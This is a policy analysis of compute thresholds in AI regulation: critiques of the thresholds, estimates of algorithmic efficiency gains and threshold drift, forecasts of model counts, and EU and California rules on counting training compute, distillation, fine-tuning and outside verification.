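A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and Heim and Koessler point out that people will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will do more harm too. But Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists factors that change risk but have little effect on training compute, such as the contents of the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work. For example, a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if one refuses to help with weapons and the other doesn't.

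Access to a model can affect its risk more than its capability does. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, and then try to train away its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The open-weight model could still be more dangerous, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

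Direct evidence on harm is scarce. The same publication reports polls from June and September 2026 that detected no rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since Claude Fable 5 launched. Such polls can miss attacks on companies and infrastructure, and these covered only a short period. They do show that a more capable model doesn't immediately produce a matching increase in harm to ordinary people.

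If compute affects risk only through capability, its correlation with risk must be weaker than both the correlation between compute and capability and the one between capability and risk, since both are imperfect. For example, if those two correlations are 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The 0.7 is close to what the major developers' models suggest, but the 0.6 is invented because nobody has measured how capability correlates with risk.

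### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, that researchers were bad at predicting which skills would appear at what scale, and that governments had never justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. She recommended an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

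Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They thought compute was a better first-stage filter than anything else a regulator could know before training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defended compute against specific alternatives, arguing that user numbers and demonstrated impact come too late because they can be measured only once a model is on the market, and that testing every new model would ruin small companies. It also claimed that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

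GPT-5 contradicts that last claim and supports Hooker's warning about gains outside pre-training. Her best-known examples are weaker evidence because they compare models by parameters rather than compute. She observed that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on more than four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times the compute, and it is common for a model to beat another trained with five times its compute. Her chart of small models beating large ones also sorts them by parameters.

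If a regulator uses compute only to filter which models to examine, it doesn't matter that compute ranks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order, as long as both are above the threshold. How closely compute must correlate with danger depends on how many models the regulator is willing to examine. Suppose the regulator wants to catch the most dangerous 5 percent of models, and that compute and danger are both normally distributed on suitable scales.

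| Correlation between compute and danger | Caught by examining the top 5% by compute | Caught by examining the top 20% by compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| 0.42 | 20% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 79% |

A moderate correlation is enough to make a compute threshold much better than chance at identifying dangerous models, as its defenders say, but it still misses many of them. A regulator that wants to miss few has to set the threshold low. The defence is therefore more convincing for Europe's threshold than for the higher ones in the American states, where officials can't extend the rules to a model that falls below the threshold.

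Hooker's objection to the specific thresholds still stands. In the data from Ho and colleagues, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and nothing in that trend identifies 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where models become dangerous. Evidence about particular dangers might one day identify such a point.

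## How algorithmic progress changes the meaning of a threshold

Suppose researchers found that models become dangerous in some specific way at 10²⁶ FLOP. The finding would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Budgets are also growing, so ordinary models use more compute every year. A fixed threshold therefore tends to miss a growing number of dangerous models and flag a growing number of harmless ones.

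### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

A new training method that reaches the same test result with half the operations doubles algorithmic efficiency. To estimate the rate for the whole field, some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date and draw a line through them. Few models reach any particular level, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

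Other researchers fit a statistical model to many results at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted standard collections of text. They started from the usual scaling law and let parameters and data count for more in later years:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

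Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters (N_eff) and more training text (D_eff) than it really has. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates combine into a single halving time h for the compute needed:

1/h = 1/h_N + 1/h_D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

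Ho and his co-authors tried around 90 versions. Their preferred version gave a halving time for the compute requirement of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten best versions together gave a similar central estimate with a wider interval.

Even that may understate the uncertainty. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. Their method can't separate better algorithms from better training text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold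 to 64-fold a year.

### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the parameters. Most of these improvements cut the compute requirement by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the move to today's basic design, produced a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

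Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Language models before 2017 mostly used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Developers have since switched to the Transformer, which compares many tokens at once. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and estimate that the switch alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between parameters and training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold.

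The switch to Transformers happened only once, and the leading developers had made it well before any government set a compute threshold. Without that switch, the efficiency gain falls from 3,360-fold to less than 10-fold. Even if all of the remaining gain came between 2017 and 2023, it would be only about 1.5-fold a year, a halving time of roughly 22 months. The capability that a threshold corresponds to could then change slowly for years, until someone invented a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM.

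But the experiments left out better training text and most of what happens after pre-training. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, and Epoch AI objects that the result depends on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude.

### Newer and faster estimates

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, now thinks progress is faster than he estimated then. In the February newsletter, he guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included. He puts an 80 percent chance on the true rate being between 2-fold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says he might give a different number on another day.

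The Rosetta Stone project put models on a single scale of capability. Its main method gave an estimate of 6-fold algorithmic progress a year, and two other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold. A simpler comparison suggests a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

Ho suspects that much of this progress comes from better data. Developers filter their training text more carefully and often add text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation requires access to a teacher,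 but that is fairly easy to get because so many strong models are available.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It drew lines through the most compute-efficient models at each level of capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

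The objection is sound if the aim is to measure how quickly the best methods improve. But a regulator may want to know how soon a capability that first appears in a 10²⁶ FLOP model will appear in a much smaller one. If the first developer wasted compute, this will happen sooner than the progress of the best methods suggests. The faster estimates may therefore be better for the first year after a capability appears, and the slower ones for later years.

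### Falling prices are something else

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the price fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

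This is the price of running a model, which depends on much more than training compute. Cheaper chips, competition and selling at a loss can all reduce it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about 3-fold a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with a fifth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes twice the training compute, but generating each token takes only a fifth as many operations. If the smaller model performs as well as the larger one, the price of running a model at that level has fallen, while the compute used to train it has doubled.

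Confusing the two rates would cause a large error. If the compute needed for a capability started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell 13-fold a year, it would be 4.6 × 10²² FLOP after three years. If it halved every 8 months instead, it would be almost 100 times as high.

### The drift formula

If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, then after t months it is:

C(t) = C × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a capability initially needs C = 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, the threshold in the American states. If the requirement halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 22.6 in 36 months (4.5 halvings), to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of only 4.8 over the same period, to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

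The European threshold of 10²⁵ lies between those two results. If the 16-month figure is right, the EU would still presume three years later that a model with this capability is risky. If the 8-month figure is right, training such a model would by then take less than half the threshold compute, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from an American think tank, says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, but gives no source. The figure matches a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to reach a set standard of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That study covers a different kind of AI and an earlier period.

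The formula can also give the time at which a capability drops below a threshold T:

t = h × log₂(C ÷ T)

For a tenfold fall, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, this is 3.32 halving times.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | FLOP needed after 36 months, from 10²⁶ | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 53 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 37 months |
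| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 28 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of almost 900, which makes it hard to correct a threshold in advance. The formula's constant halving time makes it look more precise than it is. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress comes partly in jumps and depends on the size of the training run. Improvements also differ between skills, so a model that matches an older one at mathematics with a tenth of the compute may not match it at planning an experiment.

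### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Claude models were among the most capable in 2026, so this is better evidence of how a threshold's meaning has drifted for frontier models than any extrapolation from small experiments.

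It also allows a rough check on the estimates. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Claude model at the 2026 frontier is clearly more capable. If that model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed to match Grok 3 fell by a factor of more than 4.6 in at most 22 months, or at least 2.3-fold a year. The true rate could be higher, because the Claude model is more capable and might have used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But people consider Grok 3 inefficient, so some of the fall may reflect a poor starting point rather than algorithmic progress.

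McCandlish's statement does not specify which models he meant or how far below 10²⁶ FLOP they were. It is also unclear whether he counted reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the compute used for any larger model that helped train a smaller one. Including these could determine whether a model near the threshold is above or below it. Because he said "most", some models could also be above the threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that Claude Mythos 5 probably took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would not contradict his statement.

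### Ordinary models above the line

Efficiency gains let capable models stay under a threshold, but growing budgets also push other models over it. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. By May 2025 there were at least 324. A government that set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to identify the most advanced models would have been supervising hundreds of unremarkable ones five years later.

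*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly this would happen to current thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

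| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

By contrast, Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold that stayed at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many developers train large models.

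A regulator's workload could be larger or smaller than these forecasts suggest. They cover models worldwide, including some that their developers will never offer in Europe or the United States. But they leave out many smaller or obscure models, and modified versions that a law might count separately.

So far, these forecasts can be compared with what happened only to a limited extent. A list by Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits Kumar and Manning's starting point but hardly tests their forecast. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶. McCandlish's statement suggests that the number above 10²⁶ then grew more slowly than the forecasters expected, at least at one leading company. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which also suggests slower growth, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 article predicting that GPT-6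 would probably not continue this decline.

A reliable count for late 2026 is difficult because leading developers rarely publish their compute. When Epoch AI lacks the details, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. In its own checks, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. As efficiency improves, the method will tend to overestimate compute unless Epoch AI keeps adjusting it. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Toby Ord's comparison with GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10²⁶ for pre-training alone. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence whether GPT-4.5, the best-known large model of early 2025, was above California's threshold.

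A regulator can't correct for both kinds of drift by changing a single threshold. To keep catching the same capability, it would have to lower the threshold about 2.7-fold a year, using the 2024 estimate. But Kumar and Manning report that the compute used for frontier models has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year, so the regulator would have to raise the threshold that quickly to keep it at the same distance from the frontier. After three years the two thresholds would be about 1,800 times apart. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would cover fewer ordinary models, but it would also miss more models that have become dangerous with less compute.

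### Who benefits from better algorithms

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains need not eventually make large training runs unnecessary. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the compute it already has. The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

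Suppose a large developer can use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and a small one can use 10²⁵, and a new method makes all training three times as efficient. They can now train models as good as those that previously required 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The large developer still has 100 times as much effective compute, but if a dangerous capability used to require 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the small developer can now reach it too.

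Algorithmic progress that depends on scale would strengthen the position of large developers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones have. Such progress would also slow the spread of older capabilities, though a company that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP is not small by the standards of their experiments.

However, the argument shows only that large developers can use their savings to train better models with as much compute as before. They could instead train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, and use the remaining compute for experiments or for serving customers. McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic did this for much of its 2026 range. Staying at the frontier can therefore remain expensive for a company overall even when many of its models fall below a compute threshold.

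Capabilities also spread without anyone repeating the training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. A user of an open-weight model needs only enough compute to run it.

### Which aims each kind of drift defeats

How much either kind of drift matters depends on which dangers the regulator wants to prevent. Some dangers are fixed, meaning that a model poses them once it reaches a certain capability, however many better models exist. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a stronger model. Other dangers are frontier-relative, meaning that they come from a model being ahead of all others. A model that finds software flaws no other tool can find is most dangerous when it is new, before defenders have used similar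 models to fix those flaws.

As training becomes more efficient, models with a given dangerous capability will eventually fall below a fixed compute threshold. The first such model may be well above it, in which case the regulator can examine the model, publish warnings and give others time to prepare. The threshold then works as an early warning, and preventing harm from the later models requires other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

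For dangers that depend on a model being at the frontier, growing training budgets are usually the bigger problem. The threshold still catches the newest models, but it also catches a growing number that are no longer at the frontier, which leaves officials less time for each. Raising the threshold solves this as long as the leading models are still the ones trained with the most compute. If some leading models use less compute than older ones did, a higher threshold will miss them.

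Larger compute budgets also defeat the aim of exempting small developers. A compute threshold exempts them only because they cannot afford enough compute to reach it, so as chips get cheaper, it exempts fewer of them without any decision by legislators. California's revenue test protects smaller companies from the state's heavier duties, but Europe's compute presumption has no such test.

Efficiency gains are most damaging to a rule that bans large training runs outright. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute and allow training on clusters above a certain size only if the chips are monitored. If the compute needed for a catastrophically dangerous model fell below the limit, a developer could lawfully train one in a monitored data centre, so governments would have to lower the limit. If the compute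 needed fell further, someone could train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett therefore thinks that such an agreement would also have to restrict research into better algorithms to last more than a few months.

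## Avoidance, evasion and the counting of compute

Two engineers with the same records could put a model on different sides of a compute threshold if they disagree about which operations count as training. A developer that leaves some operations out may be breaking the law, or may be reading an unclear definition in its own favour. Lawyers and researchers have described many ways to lower the count, but there seems to be no public case of a developer lowering its figure or hiding a training run to escape a compute law.

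### What counts as training

The European Commission's guidelines have the most detailed rules for counting compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table applies the guidelines to an invented model.

| Use of compute | Amount (10²⁴ FLOP) | Does it count in the EU? |
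|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic text, including text the developer threw away | 1.2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.3 | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | 0.2 | No |
| Training a larger teacher model for distillation | 20.0 | No |

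The developer's total is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the Commission counted all the compute except the teacher's, the total would be 11.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission would presume that the model is risky.

Leaving out evaluations makes sense, because counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them. By the same logic, an abandoned training run probably doesn't count if engineers restart from scratch. If they resume from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy do count, because those operations shaped the final parameters.

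Generating synthetic text can add a lot to a developer's compute total. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is most of the way to the threshold. The developer must count all of that compute even if it keeps only the best tenth of the text for training. But the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing its own. Having to give the data to competitors discourages this. The Commission could close the gap by exempting only public data that someone else generated.

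Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes hardly any compute. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train each model is added together, so a merger of two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, it is less clear whether the developer should count the base once or twice. Counting it once seems fairer because it was trained only once, and the Commission could settle this by adding a sentence.

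The EU counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so training with shorter numbers doesn't lower a developer's count. The old MTOPS formula for export controls, by contrast, gave a 16-bit calculation half the weight of a 64-bit one. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, however, which leaves room to argue about whether integer operations count. The American states avoided that argument by counting both.

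### The European one-third test

When a developer continues to train its own model, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. Different rules apply when an independent company modifies the model. That company becomes responsible for the modified version if:

C_mod > C_orig ÷ 3

C_mod is the compute used for the modification, and C_orig is the training compute of the original model. For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the limit is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, a company would reach that limit by training the model on another 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion.

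A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model in the systemic-risk class, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens in this example. The test is therefore stricter for companies that don't know the figure, which gives them a reason to find it out.

A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. When the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to qualify. Cursor's coding model took more compute for reinforcement learning than its base model took for pre-training, so it would exceed the limit at least three times over.

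The test leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The finished model took 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the first company stayed under 10²⁵ and the second used less than a third of the original model's compute. Neither has to notify the Commission, although a single company doing the same work would. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third. The test is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate such a model if it learns of it. A firmer remedy would be to count all the compute used to train a model, whichever company used it, and make the last company to modify the model responsible once the total passed 10²⁵.

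Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower limit for American law. They would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one go or in total. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1 percent, so they looked for an improvement of 2 percent, which is large enough to rule out chance:

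0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer needs 14.4 percent more compute to detectably improve a model's average loss, a figure Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15. The limit would spare regulators from tracking the 80,000 or more modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But a detectable change in average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has gained a dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

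### Fine-tuning under California's law

California has no equivalent of the one-third test, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning somebody else's model makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53.

On a broad reading of California's SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model if all the training behind it adds up to more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute's definition includes both the original training run and later modifications, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require this. He gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

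Suppose a Qwen model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Airbnb used another 10²² to adapt it for customer service (both figures are invented). Airbnb would have contributed less than 0.01 percent of the total. But because its revenue is above $500 million, it would count as a large frontier developer and have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes.

The narrow reading relies on the separate definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. Airbnb's own 10²² operations are a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The legislature's purpose also favours this reading. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". That description does not fit Airbnb well, since it is a holiday-rental company with a customer-service bot.

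But the narrow reading would exempt companies that do a lot of further training on open-weight models. Curl warns that firms such as Cursor and Character.AI could then offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Businesses can't safely assume they are exempt. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told CIO Dive that companies fine-tuning large models in-house might have direct obligations.

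Curl suggests counting all the compute in a model's history but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He expects California's Department of Technology to settle the definition, though it can only advise the legislature. "Substantial" would also need to be defined. A fixed share of the original model's compute, like Europe's one-third, would be easier to apply, but a company would still need to know that compute, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed it for Qwen. California could copy the European fallback for that case.

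The narrow reading also creates a problem when companies belong to the same group. California adds affiliates' revenues together for the $500 million test (Mayer Brown, 2025) but has no such rule for compute, so one subsidiary could do the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning, each with less than 10²⁶ operations. The obvious remedy is to add up affiliates' compute as well. Britain's tax office can similarly treat businesses as one for the VAT threshold if their owners have split them artificially.

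### Distillation

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer records the teacher's answers to a large number of prompts and trains the student to reproduce them. A developer that owns the teacher can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which is more informative than the answer alone. Customers of another company's model usually get only the answers.

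A compute count can miss most of the compute used to produce a student model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 50-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10²³, for a total of 2.2 × 10²⁴, which is less than a quarter of the European threshold. Including the larger model's own training would raise the total to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

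The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model from the count for a distilled model, but they also treat everything a developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. Under the second principle, a company's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model would still count as a systemic-risk model, however little compute the distillation took. The Commission should say which principle takes priority.

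Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. In California this would achieve less than Curl fears, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. The company would not have to publish a report on the student, but if its revenue is high enough, it must still have a safety framework and assess the risks of using the teacher internally.

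The teacher's compute is much harder to count when the teacher is a competitor's model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's report *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's November report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

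Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In the same Reuters report, an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The security agencies' accusation is not a court finding, and a developer can distill a competitor's model without trying to escape a compute threshold. But if much of a model's ability comes from distillation, its training compute understates what it took to produce that ability. A regulator could hardly correct the count, because the student's developer doesn't know the teacher's compute. The teacher's owner is better placed to act, since it can see which customers are collecting answers in bulk.

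### Lower thresholds for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds as one response to compute-saving methods. They wrote when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, but the states now use the same threshold of 10²⁶.

| Method | Claimed saving in training compute | Proposed American rule | Proposed European rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None given | Count it above 15% of original compute | Already counted |
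| Reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times | Threshold of 10²⁵ | Threshold of 10²⁴ |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, or 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious | Threshold of 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra inference | About 100 times | Add the equivalent training compute | Add the equivalent training compute |

For reuse, they also suggest a simpler rule that covers any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This would cover the unreleased teacher's student, but also a tiny model that learned one harmless task from a frontier model.

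Lowering the threshold tenfold has a similar problem, because the compute saved by distillation varies widely. In one experiment, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones (a 2.5-fold saving), while another model, MiniMA, used 50 times less. Some of the evidence for a tenfold saving comes from agents that play computer games, which may not be a good guide to language models. Since so many developers now train on text from other models, the lower threshold could also become the normal one.

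In expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. The highest compute saving, 76 percent, was for an image-recognition model; the same method saved 39 percent on one language model and 60 percent on another. The Commission's guidelines, published after the paper, already require developers to count the training behind any parameters they start from. This stops a developer from counting only the training done after expansion, but it doesn't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. This saving is ordinary algorithmic progress, and it would be odd to correct for this method and not for all the others.

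Counting extra inference, which can substitute for some training, is the least practical of the proposals. The user often decides how long a model runs on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement could be difficult, and that heavy inference may be too expensive to be an attractive way to avoid the rules.

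### Checking the figure from outside

A developer could also report a false number. The Commission asks for an estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method, but not for the bills that support the estimate. Outsiders could check a good deal using existing records.

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. It also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

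For companies that own their chips, sales records give an upper limit on how much compute they could have used. A thousand H100s running for a year at their top 16-bit speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. A company with no other chips, owned or rented, could not have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in that time. The limit doesn't hold if the company has chips missing from the sales records, such as smuggled ones.

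Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. In one set of tests it was right 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the error rate is the same for both kinds, the software would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495.

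The size of a training run is harder to hide from an electricity meter. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The 16,000-chip run in the earlier example would use about 150 times as much, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. But a power company can't tell AI training from a climate simulation, and no one has published error rates for detecting training this way.

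The most direct evidence would come from the chips. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, the best check is probably an auditor who can compare a developer's logs with its bills. Illinois will require audits, but they are not specifically meant to recount compute.

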